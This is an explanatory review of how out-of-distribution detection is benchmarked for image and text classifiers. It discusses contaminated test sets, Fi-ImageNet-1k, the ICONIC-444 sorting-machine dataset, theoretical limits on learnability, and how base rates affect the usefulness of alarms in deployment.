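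| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes, and left out the badly resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet. Each near-OOD group includes a dataset from the same source as the in-distribution images. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so their images look similar. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet for experiments that need less compute.

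The main finding, from about 40 methods, is that none performs best in every case. The table lists AUROC in percent for four detectors. One of them, ASH, trims and rescales the network's internal features before computing a score.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
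| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Gram matrices | 58.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 79.7 |

ASH is the best of these four on ImageNet-1K but does much worse than MSP on CIFAR-10. Training on altered copies of the images often helped too, though those techniques weren't designed for detection. One, AugMix, raised ASH's near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K from 78.2% to 82.2%. In a separate "full-spectrum" test, Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes to the ID side, and every method did poorly.

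Zhang and colleagues chose the near group for ImageNet-1K by measured difficulty, which is a weakness because contamination also makes a test set look difficult. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found known objects in 41.6% of their SSB-hard sample. A perfect detector would accept those images as ID, so its AUROC would be only about 79% (0.416 × 50% + 0.584 × 100%).

### Holding out classes

When the unknown classes are held out from the training dataset, known and unknown images come from the same source, as in Ahmed and Courville's tests. In the related field of open-set recognition, where classifiers must also spot new classes, researchers typically train on six of CIFAR-10's classes and test on the other four, or train on 20 Tiny ImageNet classes and test on the other 180.

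A network trained on only a few classes may not learn what a class is. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) describe a related test in which a network learns four classes, such as airplane, automobile, ship and truck, and must then reject bicycles, bees and babies. The network cannot learn from the training data how broad a category should be, and the experimenter cannot tell whether a detector responds to meaning or to low-level differences. Holding out classes also requires retraining, so this method cannot test a finished model that someone has downloaded.

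Splitting one dataset's classes into ID and OOD sets has the advantage that it can produce very similar pairs. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proposes "adjacent" OOD tests, in which ID and OOD images share as many features as possible. In a dataset of facial expressions, for example, the same face may appear in both sets with different expressions. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 overlap far less, so the paper argues that the usual near and far tests offer too little assurance for applications where familiar and unfamiliar inputs look almost the same.

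### Choosing classes by distance in a hierarchy

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) to control how close the new classes are in meaning. ImageNet arranges its classes in a tree, where an elephant is a placental, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. The distance d between two classes is the length of the path between them in the tree. For each candidate class c from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, Vaze and colleagues added up the distances to all 1,000 training classes:

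D(c) = d(c, 1) + d(c, 2) + … + d(c, 1000)

They put 1,000 classes with low totals into a "hard" set and 1,000 with high totals into an "easy" set. Scoring images by the maximum logit gave an AUROC of 78.7% on the easy set and 72.8% on the hard set. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen new classes lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points, so similarity mattered much more than the number of classes.

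The sum can rate a candidate as easy even though it may be nearly the same thing as a training class. Suppose one candidate is 2 steps from a single training class and 14 steps from each of the other 999, for a total of 13,988. Another is 10 steps from all 1,000, for a total of 10,000. The first counts as easier because its total is higher. This may help explain why Bitterwolf and colleagues found even more known objects in SSB-easy (53.4%) than in SSB-hard.

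The contamination made SSB-easy look almost as hard as SSB-hard. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors with EVA-02, a large and accurate image classifier. The lowest FPR95 was 30.0% on SSB-easy and 33.1% on SSB-hard. On the small samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues had cleaned, it was 7.3% and 24.0%.

For narrower subjects, Vaze and colleagues replaced the tree with visible attributes. Every photo in a standard collection of 200 bird species has labels for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They computed how often each attribute occurs in each species, trained a network on 100 species, and sorted the rest by how closely their attributes matched those of a training species. They pretrained the network on Places rather than ImageNet because ImageNet contains birds. AUROC was 88.3% for the easy species, which matched the training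 species least closely, and 79.3% for the others.

They also found that, across the small standard tests, a classifier's accuracy on its known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with its AUROC for detecting unknown ones. Longer training, stronger augmentation and similar changes raised MSP's AUROC on Tiny ImageNet from 57.7% to 82.7%. When a paper reports a better detector on a better classifier, the gain may therefore come only from the classifier, so the paper should report both accuracy and AUROC.

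### Mining the ID source: Fi-ImageNet-1k

In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues built a test set from pictures in ImageNet's validation set that don't belong there. They started from ReImageNet, a project that had relabelled all 50,000 validation images. Its annotators had left 2,597 images without a class, marking 474 as "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 as "uncertain".

An image without a class is not necessarily OOD, so people had to look at each one again. They had five kinds of evidence:

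- a description by GPT-5.4, which could name an ImageNet class or anything else;
- the results of a reverse image search, which might find the original picture and its caption;
- the original ImageNet label;
- the ImageNet classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image;
- the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had often confused with the original label.

One picture labelled "electric ray" in ImageNet shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. The annotators had to compare it with every class in the last two lists before accepting the picture.

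Two annotators first separately labeled each image as OOD, ID or ambiguous. To label an image OOD, an annotator had to name the object and see no object from any ImageNet class in the picture. Labels they agreed on became final. A third annotator then joined them to review the disputed images, and an image was labeled ambiguous unless all three agreed.

| ReImageNet's mark | OOD | ID | Ambiguous | Total |
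|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet-1k class | 205 | 197 | 72 | 474 |
| Uncertain | 450 | 765 | 908 | 2,123 |
| Total | 655 | 962 | 980 | 2,597 |

Even among the images that earlier annotators had placed outside ImageNet, 42% showed an ImageNet object, so one round of human checking is evidently not enough for pictures this close to the boundary. Rozumnyi and colleagues returned the 962 ID images to the ID side of the test and dropped the 980 ambiguous ones. The 655 admitted images cover 522 labels.

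The result is the hardest of the 15 test sets they compared, at least by FPR95. The table shows the best result of the 21 detectors for each test set, always with the same EVA-02 model, in percent:

| Test set | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2 | 99.8 |
| NINCO | 16.9 | 96.7 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8 | 96.2 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 48.2 | 83.3 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0 | 84.2 |

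ImageNet-1K-OOD looks slightly harder by AUROC, but about a third of its images show known objects, and its AUROC on a cleaned sample is 91.3%. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because choosing each set's best detector after the test is a form of tuning on the test data. Changing the classifier did not help much either. The lowest FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k among the eight supervised networks was 64.4%, from a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

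### What happens when the model knows the names

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight vision-language models, including CLIP. One way to use such a model as a detector is to add names of things outside the known classes to its list of class names. The score is the share of the total similarity that goes to the known names:

s(x) = A / (A + B)

A is the sum of exp(similarity/0.01) over the 1,000 known names, and B is the same sum over the added names. Suppose A is 10 for the photo of the Denison barb. If the added names are unrelated to fish and contribute 2, the score A/(A + B) is 10/12, or 83%, and the image looks familiar. If the added names also include "Denison barb", which contributes another 40, the score falls to 10/52, or 19%.

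Everything therefore depends on the list. These are the FPR95 figures in percent, averaged over the eight models:

| Added names | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven other scores) | 77.8 |
| 5,000 WordNet entries far from the known classes | 74.6 |
| 500 likely outliers suggested by a language model | 70.2 |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the known classes, from GPT-5.4 | 58.6 |
| The WordNet and GPT-5.4 lists together | 58.8 |
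| The 522 true labels | 13.8 |

When given the true labels, the models could separate most of the images, so their internal features contain enough information and they had only lacked the right names. But the last row comes from giving the model those labels, which turns the detection of unfamiliar things into ordinary classification with a longer list of classes, so it is not the result of a usable detector.

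A list that works on one test set can also fail on another. On iNaturalist plants, FPR95 was 1.2% with the WordNet list and 40.4% with the GPT-5.4 list. GPT-5.4 may have had a small advantage on Fi-ImageNet-1k because it had also described the pictures for the annotators, who kept only the pictures they could name.

### Do mislabelled images represent deployment?

The 655 images don't represent the unfamiliar inputs that most deployed classifiers receive. People approved each image as a member of an ImageNet class when they collected the dataset, so anything plainly out of place had little chance of getting in. More than half of the images show a close relative of the labelled class, such as another breed or a species of the same genus. An app for naming fish might receive many pictures like this, because its users photograph fish they believe it covers. A street camera would mostly capture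 images that are easier to reject. If one unfamiliar input in twenty were a look-alike, and the detector accepted 65% of look-alikes and 5% of other unfamiliar inputs, it would accept 8% of unfamiliar inputs overall.

A more basic objection is that Fi-ImageNet-1k is OOD only under the working rule about classes. Under the strict definition, images drawn from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, whatever they show. ImageNet's training images presumably contain similar labelling mistakes, since people gathered them in much the same way, and the network may have learned from them to label other fish "electric ray". A detector that measured closeness to the training data perfectly could therefore fail this test.

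Many of the 980 ambiguous pictures were too degraded to judge or showed an object that nobody could identify with confidence. Real cameras often produce such pictures, and an operator might well want the classifier to abstain on them, but Fi-ImageNet-1k cannot measure whether it does.

It is useful as a stress test because the images come from the same source as the ID data, so a detector gets little help from differences in camera or compression.

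### How many images are enough?

With 655 images, the standard error of a measured FPR95 is at most about two percentage points. Each OOD image is either accepted or rejected, so the measured rate is an average of n yes-or-no results. If the true rate is p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) ≤ 1/(2√n)

The limit holds because p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4. For 655 images, the standard error is at most 1.95 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.8 points either way. The 16.8-point gap between Fi-ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-1K-OOD is much larger. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked this reasoning by drawing 1,000 random sets of 655 images from each of the other 14 test sets. For each test set, the average FPR95 across the random sets was within 0.13 points of the FPR95 for the full set.

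However, the formula only describes uncertainty about more images of the same kind. NINCO has 5,879 images, which limits its standard error to 0.65 points, but they come from only 64 classes, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found acceptance rates between 3% and 98% for individual classes. If the rates for different classes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error for a new selection of classes is 25/√64, or about 3 points. More images of the same classes would not reduce this error, so someone who wants to know about unfamiliar things in general should collect more classes first.

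### A dataset built for the purpose

All these test sets reuse pictures collected for other purposes. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) instead photographed 3.1 million objects for OOD research. They used a prototype industrial sorting machine that drops small objects past a camera against a blue background. The 444 classes are 387 kinds of food, such as nuts and varieties of wheat, and 57 other materials, such as glass and stones. They ran only one class at a time and cleaned the machine after each run, so they know what each picture shows without judging it afterwards.

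They defined four classification tasks, from seven classes of almond to 324 classes of food. Near-OOD images show other foods, and far-OOD images show non-food objects from the same machine. "Extreme" images come from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures, and synthetic images imitate faults such as camera failure. The table gives FPR95 in percent for four of the 22 detectors, averaged over the tasks and two types of network:

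| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | 35.7 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 43.8 | 33.6 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| MSP | 68.8 | 60.7 | 57.2 | 62.4 |
| ASH-B | 86.5 | 80.5 | 82.3 | 81.8 |

This is almost the reverse of the OpenOOD ranking for ImageNet-1K, so a factory that relied on the ImageNet results would have chosen a poor detector. The Gram-matrix detector, one of the weakest on ImageNet-1K, was the best of the 22 here, and ASH-B came second from last. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that uniform, close-up images produce tidier internal features, which suits detectors that use those features, while researchers often developed methods like ASH on ImageNet.

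On the almond task with one of the networks, even the best detector accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts. It scored perfectly on the extreme images, but those are ordinary photographs without the blue background, which makes them easier to detect.

Near and far images share the background, the camera and the lighting, which removes most of the usual shortcuts. But each class went through the machine separately, so small changes between runs could coincide with changes of class and still serve as a shortcut.

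Krumpl and colleagues also argue for a stricter measure, FPR99, which sets the threshold to accept 99% of ID images. With a threshold that accepts 95%, the machine would throw away one good almond in twenty. Raising the acceptance rate from 95% to 99% increases the Gram-matrix detector's error on near-OOD images from 35.7% to 54.6%. FPR99 needs a large ID test set because the lowest 1% of ID scores determine the threshold. The almond task has about 2,700 ID test images, so only about 27 fall below the threshold.

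### Is a test set too easy, or impossible?

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, propose a quick check for both problems. As in Balachandran's check for leaks, they train a linear classifier (a probe) on the network's internal features to separate labelled ID and OOD images. The result is the probe's AUROC.

The reasoning behind it is that a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. In a simplified model, each class is a round cluster of points with centre μᵢ, and the classifier is linear. Long and colleagues prove that training leaves it sensitive only to the directions in which the centres differ:

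S = span(μ₁ − μ₂, …, μ_{K−1} − μ_K)

A classifier that uses only the directions separating its known classes cannot detect an unfamiliar cluster that differs from a known one only in other directions. An experiment confirmed this with artificial four-dimensional data in which two dimensions separated the classes. MSP's AUROC was about 51% when the unfamiliar cluster was moved along the other two dimensions, and rose to about 79% when it was moved along one that separated the classes. The proof for nonlinear networks needs stronger assumptions, so it is only a rough guide to real networks.

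Long and colleagues trained one network on photographs of 100 dog breeds as separate classes, and another on a single "dog" class, made from the same breeds, plus 99 classes of other objects. They tested both on 26 new breeds. MSP reached an AUROC of 74.0% with the first network and 51.4% with the second, which was not trained to tell breeds apart. New breeds are therefore a fair test for ImageNet-1K classifiers but an unreasonable one for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

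For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the probe gave these results, in percent AUROC:

| Test set | Probe | Best of ten detectors |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 99.8 | 97.9 |
| Textures | 99.3 | 97.5 |
| OpenImage-O | 97.1 | 93.8 |
| SSB-hard | 96.8 | 77.2 |
| NINCO | 93.6 | 85.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 66.5 | 58.9 |

When both numbers are close to 100%, as for iNaturalist, the test is too easy to distinguish between good detectors, though it can still reveal a broken one. When both are low, the features hardly separate the two groups, and no detector should be expected to separate them. ImageNet-V2 is an example, since it contains new photos of ImageNet's own classes, none of which count as out-of-distribution under the usual rule.

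Contamination explains a large gap, such as the one for SSB-hard, at least as well as Long and colleagues' interpretation that there is room for better detectors. The best detector's 77.2% is close to the ceiling of about 79% calculated above. The probe can exceed that ceiling because it trains on labelled SSB-hard images, so it can learn to recognise the dataset, including images that contain known objects. The probe also scored 98.7% on ImageNet-C, which consists of artificially damaged images of known classes. A high probe score means that the images differ in some way, but somebody has to look at them to find out how.

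### Medical images and text

Results from photographs may not carry over to other fields, so some fields have their own benchmarks. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) provides them for medical images, again with near and far groups. Some of its FPR95 figures are around 10%, and others are above 90%. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) tests detectors on OpenOOD, OpenMIBOOD and ICONIC-444. It searches for new settings on each benchmark because researchers had developed and tuned most of the methods on ordinary photographs.

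In text, *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) combines several constructions in one test. The software trains classifiers that sort users' requests by intent, and the test has equal numbers of unfamiliar requests at four distances:

- close: held-out intents from the same general category as the training intents;
- middle: held-out intents from other categories in the same dataset;
- far: requests from a different dataset about a different subject, such as banking questions for a general assistant;
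- very far: computer-generated gibberish.

Only datasets that group their intents into categories can supply the close set. That set is probably the most important of the four for a company with a support chatbot, because customers ask about products the bot doesn't cover far more often than they type gibberish.

Standard detectors can do very poorly on text that resembles the in-distribution data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) used SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, as near-OOD data. MSP had an FPR95 of 92.3%, and the best of three other standard scores had 61.9%. A model trained on artificial outliers had an FPR95 of 10.2%.

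### Choosing a test proxy for a deployment

The orchard classifier from earlier, which looks for diseases on apple leaves, can serve as an example.

1. List the unfamiliar inputs that the system is likely to receive, using records from a trial if there are any. In an orchard these might be pear leaves, weeds, gloves, bare soil and apple leaves with a disease that is not on the list. Decide separately whether the system should reject blurred photos of known diseases, and keep those in their own test set.

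2. Photograph as many of these as possible with the camera that the system will use. Where that is impossible, search the source of the training images for pictures that fit no class, or hold out one disease at a time and retrain. Borrow a public dataset only for what is still missing, and treat the result as a check for gross failures.

3. Make the new classes as specific as the training classes. A classifier that knows only "healthy" and "diseased" has had no reason to learn the difference between two fungi, so a new fungus may be an impossible test.

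4. Have two people inspect every image separately for known classes. Set aside those on which they can't agree, and report how many there were.

5. Run the linear probe, the smoothness score and an untrained network on the finished set. If the untrained network separates it well from the apple leaves, go back to the second step and look for images that match the training photos better.

6. Choose the size from the error that the decision can tolerate. About 600 images of one kind give a 95% interval of at most 4 points either way, and about 2,400 give 2 points. Spread them over many species, objects and days.

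7. Set the threshold by what a false alarm costs. If growers would stop using a system that rejects one good photo in twenty, use FPR99, and collect enough ID photos to measure it. Then test once, and report pear leaves, gloves and soil separately.

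## Does a good score on a proxy dataset show that a classifier recognises the unfamiliar?

A good score on a proxy dataset does not by itself show that a classifier recognises the unfamiliar, because a detector can separate one dataset from another without measuring unfamiliarity. The broadest argument against drawing that conclusion from such scores comes from Li, Lu and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, which extends their conference paper *Position* (2025). They claim that better test sets and scoring rules cannot fix detectors built on ordinary classifiers, because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes from each other.

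Their simplest demonstration uses a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplane, cat and truck. The network labelled 95% of familiar test images correctly. When they gave it pictures of dogs, its internal features overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because fur and a face are enough to tell a cat from a truck, and dogs have both. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance between features, had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Testing on the house numbers in SVHN could not have revealed this weakness, because they don't look like cats.

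Having only three classes makes the problem worse. In the simplified model of Long and colleagues, a classifier with K classes responds to at most K − 1 independent directions of difference, so this network responds to at most two and an ImageNet-1K classifier to at most 999. Larger classifiers should miss fewer kinds of unfamiliar object, but Li, Lu and colleagues found similar failures in them.

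### Uncertainty about the label

Scores such as MSP measure how unsure the classifier is about which of its labels applies, not about whether any of them does. Confusing the two leads to rejecting familiar inputs that are ambiguous and accepting unfamiliar inputs that the classifier labels confidently.

A photo of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a mug. An ImageNet-1K classifier can reasonably divide its probability among the three, even though the photo is in-distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues selected ImageNet photos that human annotators had given several labels, and tested whether detectors could separate them from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. The detectors achieved an AUROC of only about 60%.

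A small network trained only on automobiles and trucks made the opposite error, confidently labelling dogs as trucks. Its confidence covered the same range for dogs as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate them. Large networks often make such errors too. Across 14 ImageNet-1K classifiers and three OOD datasets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

Some of their other examples are weaker. Detectors did no better than chance on the "striped" images in Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had found zebras, an ImageNet class, among those images. A language example has a similar flaw. The model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it accepted as ID 95.6% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels, so under the working rule of most benchmarks those pairs are ID and the model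 was right to accept them.

### Distance from the training data

Detectors that measure distance between features can fail because the features lack the necessary information, or because irrelevant features drown it out.

Li, Lu and colleagues tested whether a network's features lack the information needed to separate ID from OOD images. They trained a linear classifier on labelled features from both, although a real detector would not have labelled OOD examples. Even with features from the largest network they tried, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC for separating ImageNet-1K from ImageNet-OOD was more than five points short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong. Their classifier was linear and used only the features just before the output. A more flexible one, or one that also used earlier layers, might separate more images.

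Irrelevant features can make unfamiliar objects harder to detect. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an unfamiliar object shifts just one of them by 3. The squared distance from the centre averages 100 for familiar images, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the 9 added by the shift is easy to miss. If the detector used only two features, including the shifted one, the familiar average would be 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and an extra 9 would stand out.

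Choosing the right features helped real detectors as well. Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the main directions in which the ID and OOD features varied, and picked the number of directions that gave the best result. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But they needed OOD images to make this choice, and it did not transfer to other OOD datasets. For one Vision Transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD images made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Tuning a detector to score well on one proxy may therefore make it worse at detecting other unfamiliar inputs.

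### Why the usual remedies fall short

Training on outliers improved detection for a CIFAR-10 classifier on most of the test sets with new classes, but not on MNIST. Li, Lu and colleagues found that it also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes from other collections and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a drop that OOD test sets don't measure. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell too, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had seen almost no change, so the size of the drop probably depends on the outliers and the training schedule.

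An extra "none of these" class worked only for objects similar to the training outliers. A network trained with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as outliers, could reject bottles and cans. It failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the outlier set.

A different objection to ensembles and other estimates of epistemic uncertainty is that this uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, even though unfamiliar objects still exist. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks as the known classes, more training data made such a detector worse, until it performed about as well as a single network. This is a good reason not to equate epistemic uncertainty with novelty, but ensembles can still be useful at realistic data sizes. They clearly beat a plain network in the comparison by Hofman and colleagues.

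Larger networks generally did better, but part of that improvement may come from exposure to the test classes during pretraining. Li, Lu and colleagues compared 54 models and found a jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. In the NINCO results, however, such exposure made little difference.

Better models of the ID data don't solve the problem either. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring each value by its true density under the familiar curve gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that wrongly places the familiar curve's centre far below 0 gives 92.1%, because it ranks lower values as more familiar. If the unfamiliar values were centred on −2 instead, the same wrong model would give 7.9%.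 The best way to score values depends on where the unfamiliar ones lie, and the ID data contain no information about that.

### When detection is possible in theory

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether any algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from ID examples alone. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows, for every combination of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

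If those combinations include every possible one, detection is not learnable, because some unfamiliar inputs may look exactly like familiar ones. Suppose half of all ID images are of kind A and half of kind B, while half of all OOD images are of kind B and half of kind C. A detector should accept A and reject C, but the best decision on B depends on the share of inputs that are OOD, written α:

error if it accepts B = α/2

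error if it rejects B = (1 − α)/2

When α is 1%, accepting B gives an error of 0.5%, while rejecting it gives 49.5%. When α is 90%, accepting B gives an error of 45%, while rejecting it gives 5%. ID training data contain no information about α, so no algorithm can always make the right choice.

The difficulty remains with AUROC, even though that measure does not depend on α. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

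Fang and colleagues proved that, for standard networks with scores such as MSP or energy, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, though enormous. But for a single known class, the model must also be flexible enough to represent almost any division of those images into familiar and unfamiliar, so the result is little help in practice.

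Detection becomes possible when the developer can rule out the hard cases. Suppose every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ from every familiar one. With enough training data, almost every familiar input will be within τ/2 of a training example, so a detector can accept inputs that close to an example and reject the rest. Fang and colleagues note that a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds under these conditions if the input space is suitably bounded and the known classes are themselves learnable. More generally, if there are finitely many possible distributions of familiar inputs, detection is learnable exactly when a single rule can be nearly optimal for both the familiar inputs and every allowed kind of unfamiliar input.

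The case with a gap of τ corresponds to far-OOD data. Near-OOD data may overlap with the familiar inputs, and Fang and colleagues do not settle when such data can be detected. A high score on house numbers therefore shows that the classifier succeeds in a setting where detection is already known to be possible in theory, and gives little evidence about harder settings.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by relaxing the definition of learnability. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one guarantee on the amount of data covers all cases, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount needed can vary between cases. Several negative results become positive under the weaker requirement. This weaker guarantee is less useful to a developer, who may not know how much data an unknown kind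 of input requires.

### Limiting the claim

These results concern detectors that must handle a wide range of unfamiliar inputs, and a developer can avoid many of the difficulties by claiming less. *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* (Farquhar and Gal, 2022) criticises the definition of OOD as any difference in distribution, because people can then mistake progress on a limited problem for progress on OOD data in general. It distinguishes transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and provides a template for stating which shifts a piece of research covers. Judging by the names, a blurred dog photo would come from a transformed distribution, and a house number shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier from a complement. Yang and colleagues similarly call OOD detection "notoriously ill-defined".

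A limited claim about the orchard classifier might be that it rejects 90% of pear leaves photographed in daylight with a particular phone. Anyone can test this on new photos of pear leaves, because they form a distribution that people can sample. The result doesn't show whether the classifier rejects gloves or weeds, which need their own tests.

Li, Lu and colleagues partly accept this reply. They agree that an "anything else" class can work if its training examples share a common structure and represent the inputs that will arrive later. But they object that developers often cannot meet this condition. A self-driving car, for example, may encounter a different unfamiliar object each time. Limited claims therefore suit a classifier used in an orchard better than one used on public roads.

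### How large is the gap?

Balachandran responds to Li, Lu and colleagues and finds the same kind of gap in separate experiments, which covered seven datasets and 19 settings without the leak described earlier. Balachandran calls the signals "decodable but not detectable" because a linear classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD examples reached AUROCs between 87% and 100%, but no detector fitted only to ID data closed the gap.

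The gap between the linear classifier and the detectors varies widely. For memos, once Balachandran had removed them from training, the linear classifier reached 98.5% and the Mahalanobis detector 93.7%. For scientific documents, the figures were 95.9% and 86.2%. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the linear classifier reached 88.2%, while the detectors scored between 51% and 60%. The comparison is only approximate because the two methods use different signals from the network. A detector with the memo result could still be useful despite the gap, but one with the Mac result is close to guessing.

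Another possible reply is that some detectors measure more than label uncertainty. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested this with 56 models, 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets. If a detector only spots inputs that are difficult for the classifier, it should separate OOD images from correctly classified in-distribution images much better than from misclassified ones. Two detectors that use internal features, NNGuide and the Gram-matrix method, separated OOD images from both groups almost equally well. The paper interprets this as a genuine ability to distinguish OOD inputs from difficult familiar ones.

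The lack of a difference is not enough to support that conclusion, because a detector that did badly in both comparisons would show no difference either. The Gram-matrix method was among the weakest on ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD, and it responded strongly to resizing artefacts in the LSUN experiment. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) instead describes the difficulty of separating misclassified ID images from OOD images as an overlooked limitation of existing methods.

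### Agreement across many proxies

A ranking that holds across many varied proxies is better evidence than a single score, because a shortcut that works on one dataset is unlikely to work on all of them. With fixed settings and all the training data, ODIN beat MSP on 14 of Tajwar and colleagues' 16 dataset pairs. If the methods were equally likely to win each pair and the pairs were independent, ODIN would do at least this well about once in 480 times. But the pairs reuse the same few datasets and are far from independent, so the evidence is weaker than this probability suggests.

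Such agreement is also uncommon, as the results from OpenOOD and the sorting machine showed. Even a stable ranking only compares detectors with each other. A detector that accepts 60% of unfamiliar inputs may rank above one that accepts 80%, whichever proxy is used, and still fail to reject most unfamiliar inputs.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur, but the share of a detector's rejections that are correct depends heavily on it. Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 5%, and one input in 100 is OOD. Among 10,000 inputs, it wrongly rejects 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, or 495, and correctly rejects 95 of the 100 OOD inputs. Only 95 of its 590 rejections, or 16%, are correct.

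The table shows how this changes with the share of OOD inputs and with FPR95, again for 10,000 inputs:

| OOD inputs | FPR95 | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 66.5% | 33.5 | 495 | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 0% | 100 | 495 | 17% |

If one object in 100 on the sorting machine were an unfamiliar food, even a perfect FPR95 would barely raise the share of correct alarms above 16%, because the threshold would still reject one familiar input in twenty. Accepting more familiar inputs helps more. If the Gram-matrix detector accepted 99% of ID images instead of 95%, its share of correct alarms would rise from 11% to 31%, but it would catch only 45 of every 100 unfamiliar objects instead of 64.

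A detector with many false alarms can still be useful. In the original example, a person who checks the 590 alarms finds 95 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs without looking at the other 9,410. Only about one in 1,900 of the accepted inputs is unfamiliar, compared with one in 100 before screening. This benefit depends on the 5% error rate holding for the inputs that arrive. If the unfamiliar ones were as difficult as Fi-ImageNet-1k, where the best detector accepted 65%, about one accepted input in 146 would be unfamiliar, so the detector would add little protection.

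### From proxy scores to performance in use

In a deployed system, mistakes usually matter more than whether an input was OOD. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that developers of safety-critical systems should judge a monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions. In experiments on popular datasets, they found that good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors on OOD detection does not identify the one that catches errors best.

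The best detector of unfamiliar inputs may not prevent the most errors, as the base-rate example shows. Suppose the classifier is 90% accurate on familiar inputs. It makes 990 mistakes on the 9,900 familiar inputs and mislabels all 100 unfamiliar ones. A perfect OOD detector, with an AUROC of 100%, would remove those 100 mistakes and leave the other 990, about 91% of the total. A detector with a lower AUROC could prevent more errors if it also rejected many of the misclassified familiar inputs.

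Guérin and colleagues used standard datasets, so they did not directly compare proxy scores with performance on a deployed system's inputs. Krumpl and colleagues' sorting machine was closer to industrial conditions, but it was a prototype, and the researchers chose which objects to drop into it.

A detector's misses are hard to measure after deployment because they do not appear in a log of alarms, so someone has to check accepted inputs as well. In the base-rate example, only 5 of the 9,410 accepted inputs are unfamiliar, so a random check of 1,000 would find an average of about 0.5 misses. Checking the accepted inputs with the lowest scores would find misses faster, but it would overlook those that scored as highly as familiar images, such as dogs that the three-class network took for cats.
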